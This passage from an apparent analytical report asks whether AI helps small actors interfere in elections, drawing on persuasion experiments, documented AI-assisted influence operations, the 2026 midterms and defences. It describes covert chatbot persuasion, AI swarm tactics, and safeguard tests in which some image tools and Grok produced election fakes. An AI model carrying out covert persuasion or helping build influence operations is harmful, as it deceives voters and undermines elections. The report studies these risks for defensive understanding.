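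Eady and colleagues then checked whether the posts were associated with changes in users' views between April and the election. Users who received more of the posts did not measurably move towards Trump on eight policy issues, see the candidates as further apart, or vote differently. The estimated change in Trump's vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't exclude a small one. Users' exposure to the posts wasn't random, and the estimates depend heavily on the 1% of users, about 15 people in a sample of 1,496, who received most of the posts. On most of the policy questions, the study could rule out only effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. It covered only Twitter posts, not Facebook or the effects of hacking.

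### Campaigns that have nothing to hide

Legitimate campaigns don't do much better, although they have more money and can use their own names. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reviews 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and adverts, and reports nine new ones on door-to-door canvassing. For contact in the last two months before a general election, the earlier experiments suggest that a campaign persuades about one voter in 800, or about one in 175 on the most optimistic estimate they support.

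In the nine new experiments, canvassers spoke to voters on their doorsteps and the average effect was still zero, so lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the end of a campaign, voters have already heard the arguments they care about, and most of them follow their party. Contact earlier in the year sometimes had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded before election day.

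Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels to choose. The average effect on ballot measures was about 3 percentage points. An attacker with few resources is therefore a bigger threat to a local referendum than to a presidential election, especially since a few hundred votes can decide a local contest.

None of these campaigns used conversational AI, which moved preferences in the 2024 presidential race by a few points when people were paid to talk with it. Velez and colleagues designed their 2026 field experiment to test how persuasive AI remains when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

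### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had an agenda

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice input, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants had four weeks to get used to it. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

| Group | Chatbot during the next eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
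|---|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary | Unrelated topic |
| Covert persuasion | Argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally | Unrelated topic |
| Open persuasion | Ordinary | One openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income |

The researchers chose universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, because it should have been easy to argue about. Few Americans have a settled view of it, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money. The researchers also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

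The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on its home page. After three weeks of this help, the share rose to 60%. Without it, the chatbot would have needed about 11 more weeks to reach as many people. Over the whole period, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

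| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect on the full set of questions was a change of 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

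Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. Among those who completed the final survey, membership of the covert group raised the share who encountered the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this share gives the effect on the people who encountered the argument because of the experiment:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The argument did not reach about half of its audience, which accounts for a factor of two. Among the people it did reach, it was about a fifth as strong as the open conversation.

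One reason is that the chatbot said little about basic income, typically 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open version. Another is that the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert remarks were weeks old. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to make the argument in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of encountering it was 0.14 standard deviations, still only about two fifths of the open conversation's effect.

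More repetition did not seem to help. The third of users whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for the argument encountered it more than twice as often as the bottom third, but were no more persuaded by it.

The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased or say it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot covertly tried to persuade users might therefore lose customers, though participants did not use the chatbot noticeably less during the experiment.

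### An attacker who owns no chatbot

The experiment imitates a company that secretly changes its own product. An outside attacker has more trouble reaching people because it has no regular users, no month in which to earn their trust, and probably no money to pay them for ten conversations a week. People also rarely bring up elections with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting.

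But an attacker has freedoms that a company lacks. The experimental chatbot mentioned basic income at most once in a relevant session, to avoid suspicion. Someone with disposable accounts can argue openly and at length, and can go to forums where people already discuss politics. The experiment is strong evidence that AI would persuade people less in ordinary chatbot use than in paid conversations, but it is weak evidence about a covert network on social media, because it did not test social media posts or groups of accounts.

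A group could instead openly invite people to talk to its AI, but many people dislike the idea. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to think of an issue they cared about and imagine contact from a campaign on the other side. They randomly varied whether the description mentioned a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the aim was to exchange information or to persuade.

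On seven-point scales, participants rated contact from an AI just over half a point less acceptable, and rated the organisation behind it about half a point worse. Yet they were no less willing to take part. Interest was modest either way, averaging 3.6 in the United States and 3.8 in the United Kingdom.

People were reacting to a description and might respond differently to a real invitation. If the results hold, they matter most to political parties, which need to keep voters' trust over time. A covert attacker loses trust only if people discover the AI, and even then a group with an invented name has little reputation to lose.

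### The case for swarms

Schroeder and colleagues think the Internet Research Agency's poor results on Twitter were partly due to the limits of human staff, who are expensive, work slowly and can try only a few approaches. They expect AI swarms to overcome those limits.

The accounts in a swarm keep lasting identities, remember past interactions, and need little human direction. They vary what they say while pursuing shared goals, and can operate on several platforms. Older bots mostly repeated fixed messages, which made them easier to spot.

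Swarms might overcome the shortage of attention and trust in three ways. They could infiltrate receptive communities and win followers there. They could make many seemingly independent people appear to agree, which could be persuasive because people often judge an opinion by how many of their peers hold it. And they could constantly test different messages and keep the ones that get the best response.

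| What a swarm would have to do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Pass as human in conversation | Documented in an experiment |
| Join an online community without being noticed | Documented in one forum, by researchers |
| Change minds through false consensus | Partly supported by a small experiment |
| Improve its messages through constant testing | Projected |
| Do all of this at scale with little human direction | Projected |

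Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) say in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there is no clear evidence yet that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect teams of people and AI to come first, with the people supplying local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms. A small group is likely to lack these.

### Testing the steps

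The evidence that AI can pass as human is fairly strong. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked on problems in three-member text chats, some of which included undisclosed AI teammates. Afterwards, participants identified 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the humans, which was statistically no better than chance. Software could distinguish the two accurately from the same conversations, so a platform may be able to detect an AI account that readers take for human.

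Researchers at the University of Zurich have shown that AI accounts can enter a real community. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They told the forum's moderators only after the experiment ended. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. In 43% of them, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience, for example as a trauma counsellor.

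Some of the accounts received between 6 and 12 "deltas", which members award to comments that change their view. But an audience is unusually easy to find on r/ChangeMyView, because its members ask for opposing arguments. The AI's comments also appeared in 1,515 different threads, so the accounts seldom returned to a discussion. The experiment shows that AI can join a community unnoticed, but not that it can become a trusted and influential member over a period of months.

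The evidence on false consensus is more mixed. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put each of 127 people in a group chat with three AI agents. On factual questions, people's opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them from the start. The changes were smaller and less consistent on questions about values.

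Some participants instead became more certain of their original view, often because the agents sounded scripted or seemed to be working together. A false majority may therefore be better at changing what people think is true than what they want, and a clumsy one may backfire. The experiment was small and took place in a chat window, so it is weaker evidence about a social network where the agents pose as fellow citizens.

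Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that a swarm's influence could spread from the people it contacts to others. The closest test of this used a much simpler method. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, selected 2,442 Reddit posts and comments and gave most of the people who wrote them a symbolic award from either an apparent human or an obvious bot. The awards did not make recipients more active or bring more attention to their later contributions. Recipients seemed to post less when a bot said it had chosen the winner by lottery. Simple automated attention apparently does not spread far, though an AI that holds real conversations might do better.

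Constant testing is the most speculative step. A swarm can count likes, shares and replies, but it can't measure whether anyone has changed their mind, and texts that seem persuasive often aren't. Testing is therefore more likely to help a swarm attract attention than persuade people.

Testing different versions of a post also requires an audience. Suppose that 1% of viewers share one version and 1.5% share another. A swarm would need almost 8,000 views of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Schroeder and colleagues imagine millions of small tests. A million tests of this kind would take more than 15 billion views, whereas Twitter counted 288 million views of Russian accounts' posts in two and a half months around the 2016 election. Larger differences are easier to detect and better methods need fewer views, but a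 small group can't learn from these tests if nobody sees its posts.

Even a very capable swarm can directly reach only people who are online. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note that about 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and that radio was still the most widely used source of news across 38 African countries. But the people online include many journalists and politicians, who may repeat a false consensus to everyone else if they mistake it for public opinion.

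### Harm without persuasion

An attacker who doesn't need to change anyone's opinion can avoid many of these obstacles. Harassment, for example, only has to reach its target. A journalist or candidate usually reads at least some of their own messages, and the attacker succeeds if the target stops speaking in public. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to make such abuse cheaper and harder to recognise, because thousands of invented people could respond to whatever the target says. The target may have withdrawn before investigators discover that the critics are fake. Swarms on this scale are still a projection, but a language model can already write abuse in many different voices.

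Convincing people of a false claim about when or how to vote is probably easier than convincing them to abandon a party, since propaganda about unfamiliar claims changed far more minds than arguments about familiar policies did. The American election experiment did not test this, because its AI argued about the candidates and gave no false information about the voting process. Reaching the right voters before they hear the correct information would still be a serious obstacle.

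Distrust may spread even when a campaign is exposed, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some attackers would welcome exposure. People already doubt that real users are human. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, participants mistook more than a quarter of their human teammates for AI. Writing about 2016, Eady and colleagues similarly point out that a foreign campaign can succeed through the domestic reaction it provokes, even if its posts persuade nobody. None of these papers measures how much distrust a campaign causes or how long it lasts.

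Some operations may target language models rather than human readers. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that language models will learn from them. The attacker would not need to attract readers, but the claims would reach only people who ask a chatbot about the relevant subject. The evidence from Claude suggests that few people ask about elections.

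Flooding social media with AI posts could make it harder for small attackers to get noticed. Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms and readers to respond by relying more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. That would favour politicians, celebrities and large media companies over small groups using a language model and new accounts.

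## How campaigns have used AI so far

If AI has made election interference possible for people who could not manage it before, some of them should have appeared by now. Since 2024, AI companies, regulators and journalists have documented dozens of covert campaigns that used AI. Established organisations seem to have run most of them, but a single consultant ran the cheapest.

### A $150 recording of the president

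Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of homes in the state received an automated call that used AI to imitate President Joe Biden's voice. The call encouraged people to skip the primary: "Your votes make a difference in November, not this Tuesday." This was misleading, because voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November.

The political consultant Steve Kramer was behind the call. According to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, he paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording. Fortune (2024) reports that Kramer said he acted alone, although he had done some work for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals for the nomination.

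Kramer was close to being a low-resource attacker. He spent little on the recording and had no state backing, but he had a professional's knowledge of campaigning. AI supplied only the voice, so Kramer still had to arrange the calls. The $150 does not include their cost. A human impressionist could have recorded the same message in any earlier election, so AI probably made the imitation cheaper rather than giving him a new ability.

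The method avoided most of the obstacles that stop small campaigns from reaching people. Kramer could reach voters by phone without fake accounts or followers, and he relied on Biden's credibility instead of building his own. The call only had to convince people who already supported Biden that this vote didn't matter, which did not require changing their politics.

It is unclear how many people stayed at home because of the call. Kramer denied that it reduced turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, but Biden could have lost some votes to the call and still won easily.

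The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls in the United States, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. If collected, the fine would cost him 40,000 times what he paid the magician for the recording. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) cites the Truth in Caller ID Act, a law against disguising where a call comes from.

In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges, which could have sent him to prison for decades, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer admitted to creating the calls and testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI.

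Kramer lost a separate civil case brought by the League of Women Voters and three individual voters. According to the League, the court found that he had broken the Voting Rights Act and three other laws. The judge awarded each of the three voters $7,500 and banned Kramer from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. In December, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he had refused to pay the FCC's fine, and a lawyer on the voters' side said Kramer planned to defy the court's order too.

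### How OpenAI rates an operation's reach

Many of the more detailed public cases come from OpenAI. It has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation's content spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. Its ratings from 2026 illustrate five of the six categories:

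| Category | Operation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chinese posts about US tariffs and technology | The posts stayed on one platform and did not spread |
| 2 | Iranian social media comments | Few people liked, viewed or answered them |
| 3 (lower end) | A Russian campaign to promote a supposed research institute | It used several platforms, with some signs of reaching real audiences |
| 4 | Iranian articles under invented names | About a dozen online outlets published them |
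| 5 | A Russian operation in Latin America | News media repeated a hoax and a politician responded |

Most operations score 1 or 2. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reports that none of the first five operations OpenAI described, in May 2024, scored above 2. Their operators used AI to write and translate posts and to debug their software.

The scale measures how far an operation's content spreads, not whether it persuades anyone. If a government denies a false story and everyone believes the denial, the story has still spread far enough for a high rating. One lucky hoax can also raise the rating of an operation that otherwise fails. Because the rating covers everything an operation does, a high rating is not evidence that AI was responsible for the operation's reach.

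Ratings can also depend on appearances. In October 2024, OpenAI put an operation called Stop News in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have "information partnerships" with other organisations. OpenAI (2025) later reported that the operation's main X account for Africa had 172 followers and that none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its YouTube channel, which used an AI newsreader, averaged 5,100 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

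### Chinese comments that went nowhere

The two campaigns described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) used AI for the work that the Internet Research Agency's writers had done by hand. The campaigns' operators prompted ChatGPT in Chinese to write comments in English, then posted them from accounts on which they posed as Americans and other ordinary users.

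The first campaign blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. A private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments was probably behind it, apparently through its social media team. The staff used ChatGPT to write comments, make comic strips, edit images, help with their reports, and write software to log in to accounts and manage them across several platforms. They set the strategy themselves, which included building convincing personas over time, keeping backup accounts and combining ordinary posts with Facebook adverts.

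The operators of the second campaign used terms typical of China's police and security system, but OpenAI could not establish whom they worked for. They had ChatGPT write large batches of short comments and draw political cartoons, and asked for material in English, Chinese, Italian and Japanese. One user described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with posts.

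OpenAI found no evidence that either campaign spread much beyond its own accounts. Some accounts related to the second campaign had few or no followers, and X suspended them. The campaigns had staff, software and fluent text in several languages, but almost no audience. Like the Internet Research Agency's figures, these cases suggest that cheaper posts do little for a campaign whose accounts nobody follows.

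Neither campaign looks like the work of amateurs. The company had government clients before it used ChatGPT for this work, and AI made its employees more productive. A group of three people could copy the writing and much of the software, but this evidence suggests they would gain very little from doing so.

### An institute made of other people's research

Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a more elaborate project, in which operators very likely in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, a website that presented itself as a community of experts in Israel. The country rankings in the site's "sovereignty index" favoured Russia.

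AI did only a small part of the work. ChatGPT wrote replies to real users on the newsletter platform Substack, posts promoting the institute's articles, and German posts for a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the German government. It also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels. Most of the website's articles were copied from elsewhere on the internet (34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked), sometimes with the wrong author's name. For example, the site credited an article on migration policy to an Australian professor of food science.

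Copying costs even less than generating text, and the results can be better. The institute got real academic research for free and could list famous names beside it. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor whom the site listed as an expert, told Fortune that she had no connection with it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). Other listed experts had died before the institute existed. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that at least three of the Council's current and former experts were listed and had never heard of the institute.

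The operators did not use AI everywhere it would have helped. One article called Germany's former governing parties the "Svetofor coalition", apparently because a machine translator had left the Slavic word for "traffic light" untranslated. A Telegram channel that posed as an American news outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". ChatGPT could have corrected both in seconds. An organisation with access to a capable model can still publish bad English, perhaps because the people who write its website are not the ones who use the model.

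The institute's social media accounts had few subscribers, and their posts typically got few views. The Telegram channels did better, and most had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. If all twelve were in that range, they would have at most about 240,000 followers in total, and probably fewer individual people, since some may follow several channels. ChatGPT made the channels' logos but, as far as OpenAI reports, wrote posts for only one of them, so AI-written text can't explain most of this audience.

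It is also unclear who controlled the institute. A few real people in Israel appear to have represented it at conferences, and OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. The institute says it is a legitimate think tank and that other people's use of its work does not prove it cooperated with them.

### Fake leaks in Latin America

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, describes the first operation OpenAI has placed in Category 5. Russian operators tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics there, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. They appear to have controlled a research group, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader, "Mia Clark".

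The center had real employees, who seem not to have known that they were working for Russians. They did research in good faith, and Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they, not AI, produced much of what the center published. The operators discussed pay scales and decided whom to hire and fire. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors.

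The operators used ChatGPT for some of the fakes, creating supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes fake recordings of a Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians and of a water company employee in Bolivia. In the Bolivian recording, which came out during protests in May 2026, the supposed employee claimed that the government was about to cut off the water supply to La Paz, which the government denied.

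The hoax that spread furthest needed hardly any technology. The operators said they had emailed schools in Peru, posing as a regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

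One email therefore led a politician on another continent to respond. The operation is strong evidence that a campaign can reach the news with a few well-chosen fakes. It is weak evidence that AI made this possible, because anyone could have sent a fake email twenty years ago, and the operators' advantage was knowing that Bandera's name would anger Poles.

The operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports are not a reliable record of their success. Even the official denials show only that a story became hard to ignore, not how many people believed it.

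This was an established organisation, or at least one with enough money to employ people abroad. OpenAI did not attribute it to a particular group, but found signs of a connection to Politology, which reportedly took over influence work from the network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman behind the Internet Research Agency. A decade after the 2016 election, his apparent successors were still hiring staff and writing reports for their bosses, using ChatGPT for some of the work.

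### Iranian articles under invented names

The Iranian operation in the same announcement is better evidence that AI can replace skilled labour. Its operators invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to improve long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write emails pitching the articles to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the invented names, published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026.

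This is fewer than seven articles a month, which a single productive freelancer could write, so the AI mainly contributed quality rather than volume. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the articles read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, and that an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years earlier.

Some of the outlets had large audiences, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but the articles often attracted few comments or reactions. One of the invented writers posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts in advance. Middle East Monitor, based in the UK, published at least 21 articles by four of the writers and later removed their author pages.

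The same operators used the same AI to generate batches of social media comments, which reached almost nobody. Their articles got further because they ran in outlets that already had readers. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees this pattern across its 30 cases, with operations that get material into real media outlets tending to reach more people than those that rely on fake accounts. This may be partly because more skilled teams are the ones that try to place material in real outlets.

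OpenAI could not identify the operators but thought they resembled a commercial firm running a campaign for a client. The size of the team is unknown, but seven invented names and a hundred articles do not require a large one. Three people with an AI subscription could therefore copy this operation more easily than the others, though they would still need to know which editors accept work from strangers.

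### Who is missing from the record

None of the operations OpenAI described in these three announcements was clearly the work of an attacker with few resources. However, OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, so its cases are not a random sample of campaigns and are weak evidence that AI has mainly helped established organisations.

An AI company can see very little of an operation that uses its models. In February 2026, OpenAI reported a Chinese operation in which it had found a single ChatGPT account. It learned about the rest because the account's user had uploaded reports on the work. CyberScoop reports that the operation appeared to involve hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the operators ran in China. Its managers apparently still used hundreds of employees even though they had access to AI.

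Operators also move between AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that an influence operation Anthropic exposed that year came from an actor OpenAI had already disrupted in 2024. Neither company could have seen all of that actor's work from its own records. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with either company.

People who get caught are also more careless than average. The Russian operators in Latin America wrote their internal reports with ChatGPT, which Linvill thinks helped to get them caught. A person working alone has no manager to report to, and may look like any other user who asks for help with a political post. OpenAI's methods are therefore probably better at finding organisations than at finding individuals.

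Finally, OpenAI chooses what to publish, and it has its own interests. It relies on data centres, and its June announcement was about foreign campaigns against data centres and against OpenAI itself. The evidence may be sound, but the choice of cases can mislead readers about which campaigns are common. GZERO Media's *Generative influence* reports that Josh Goldstein, one of the researchers behind the GPT-3 propaganda experiment, warned against reading too much into OpenAI's May 2024 report.

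These biases affect the evidence about who uses AI more than the evidence about who succeeds with it. A campaign that reaches a large audience usually leaves traces outside the AI company, such as news stories, fact-checks or complaints from voters. Kramer's call became public because thousands of people heard it. If small groups had often achieved something similar, more cases like his would probably be known. Many small groups may be using AI unnoticed, but probably few have had a large effect. A small effect on a local election could easily be missed.

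### Warnings before the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first national American elections since AI began to out-persuade expert humans in experiments. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported in October what a person familiar with US intelligence said each country had already been targeting:

| Country | Target |
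|---|---|
| Russia | Individual members of Congress who had supported Ukraine |
| China | Particular races that mattered for US policy on China |
| Iran | Trust in the electoral system as a whole |

Russia was the most active online. Drozdiak's sources said there was no evidence of foreign attempts to attack voting systems or interfere with the count.

The evidence about AI was weaker than the headline suggested. Officials and researchers feared that the three countries would use AI to plan large campaigns against the midterms, as they had done elsewhere, but it was not clear that they were doing so. Moldova was one precedent. Anthropic said in September that it had closed accounts that used Claude to produce material for Russian state media, including invented claims about Moldova's president before the country's 2025 parliamentary elections.

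Most of the warnings were about states that had interfered in elections before. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, worried that AI agents can now run a campaign from start to finish. A small group would need that ability too, but Schafer named Russia, China and Iran as the beneficiaries. These countries already have staff and experience, and an agent that handles routine work would let them attempt more.

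Another concern was that propaganda could reach voters through chatbots. The research group CASM Technology found that chatbots cited falsehoods from a Russian propaganda group as legitimate information in response to nearly 500 of 3,000 queries. People already suspected that propagandists were writing for language models, but this evidence is more direct. The effect on an election would depend on how often voters ask chatbots about these subjects, and few conversations with Claude are about elections.

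The US government had also cut back its own monitoring. The Trump administration had closed the FBI's task force on foreign influence and a similar centre in the intelligence services, saying they restricted free speech. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry had weakened before the vote. Because fewer people were looking for interference, a lack of reported cases is weaker evidence that there was none.

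The effect of foreign campaigns would be hard to measure even with better monitoring. As Drozdiak points out, many of them try to shift opinion on a broad issue, such as support for Ukraine, rather than the result in a particular district. A voter who becomes slightly less keen on helping Ukraine may still vote for the same candidate.

### Political adverts made with AI

Most of the visible AI content in the midterms came from openly run American campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had counted 164 AI-generated political adverts by early September, with an estimated $80 million spent on them. A month later, it estimated more than 200 adverts and over $100 million in spending, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026).

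In Texas, the campaign of the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton distributed a video of the Democrat, James Talarico, appearing to rewrite the Bible. AI generated the scene, but it used remarks Talarico really made, and a notice 20 seconds into the video said that some of it was AI-generated. Viewers could object to the advert and know whom to blame, so it was not election interference in the sense of a covert influence operation. Kramer, by contrast, hid the source of his call and made it seem to come from the candidate it was meant to hurt.

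An advert can mislead people even when its sponsor is known. For example, someone who sees only the first 15 seconds of the Talarico video misses the notice. No federal law regulates AI in political adverts, so whether a use is lawful depends largely on state law and on general rules such as those that applied to Kramer's call. Adverts with known sponsors still need to be counted separately from covert foreign operations, because adding 200 adverts to a list of those operations would make covert interference look far more common than the evidence suggests.

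A small group can now make a video that looks like a Senate campaign's, but it can't buy the same airtime. The September figures work out at almost $490,000 per AI-generated advert. AI may have made the videos much cheaper to produce, but campaigns and their supporters spent this money largely on showing them to voters. AI-generated adverts accounted for about 1% of the more than $10 billion spent on political adverts.

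## Defences and their effect on attackers

Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to adapt to any technical defence against AI swarms, so they think defenders should aim to make attacks more expensive and easier to detect. This could work well against attackers with few resources, who may give up at an obstacle that a government would pay to overcome.

Defences hurt small groups most when they add a fixed cost to each campaign. If a defence adds $2,000 of work to every campaign, it uses up 40% of a $5,000 budget but less than 0.02% of the $12 million that Project Lakhta spent in 2016. A defence that adds $1 to the cost of each fake account takes the same share of both budgets if the larger campaign runs proportionally more accounts.

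### Requests that AI models refuse

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, tested whether AI companies stop people from making false evidence of election fraud. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that most chatbots refused to write a hundred descriptions of fake images for image generators, but xAI's Grok wrote them.

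The tools that make images, audio and video were more compliant. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every tool the researchers tested produced convincing fakes. These included a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and a memo on federal letterhead about millions of ineligible voters.

The researchers repeated the image tests in October 2026. ChatGPT consistently drew cartoons instead of the realistic fakes it had sometimes made before. But Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one company had really improved across six image generators. OpenAI's progress suggests that the other companies could tighten their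 safeguards too.

Safeguards on text seem stronger, at least in the developers' own tests. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 600 requests about elections, half harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 handled all of them correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about one wrong. In longer simulated conversations, where someone builds up an influence operation step by step, Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%. At those rates, a campaign that makes thousands of requests would get some help, although Anthropic also monitors how people use its models.

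Anthropic tested whether its models could run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards on. With safeguards off, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, though they would still have needed a lot of human direction. For these two models, safeguards prevent much more of this misuse than a lack of ability does.

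An AI's refusal does little to hinder a large organisation, where an employee can do the work instead, but it is a bigger obstacle for someone relying on the AI for a skill they lack. A professional operation can also continue despite many refusals. Anthropic traced a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, with more than 1,000 fake accounts on X, to a technology company in Istanbul. Claude refused several of the operators' requests in whole or in part, once after recognising a document as political defamation. The operators continued to develop the platform until Anthropic removed their account.

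### Closing accounts

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes an influence operation that looks much more like the work of a low-resource attacker than those OpenAI has reported. One person in Bangladesh used Claude to invent news in Bengali that favoured the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. The operator automated most of the process and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for livestreams aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. Matching videos appeared on several channels across three platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that the material reached a wider audience or that the party was involved.

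Anthropic closed the operator's 29 Claude accounts. If Musser's assumption about the work each closure causes is right, one person would need roughly two to seven working days to replace them. Anthropic expects the operator to try again and has built tools to recognise the same behaviour.

Anthropic also closed four accounts whose users prepared material for Russian state media. Claude let individual staff produce much more than they could have alone, but the outlets already had editors and an audience, and still had them after the bans. The operator in Bangladesh may have had nothing to broadcast without AI. Account bans are therefore a bigger setback for a small operation, if it can't easily get the same help elsewhere.

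### Persuasion in the companies' safety frameworks

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of these abilities in its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, it announced that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its Model Spec (a description of how its models should behave), limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

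Fortune (2025) reports that the same update changed an earlier commitment not to release any model with more than a "medium risk", and that safety experts disagreed about the new version. Some welcomed its clearer categories. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding important risks.

Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025 and added harmful manipulation to its own framework. OpenAI still covers the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Preparedness Framework may change again, since OpenAI was working on another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

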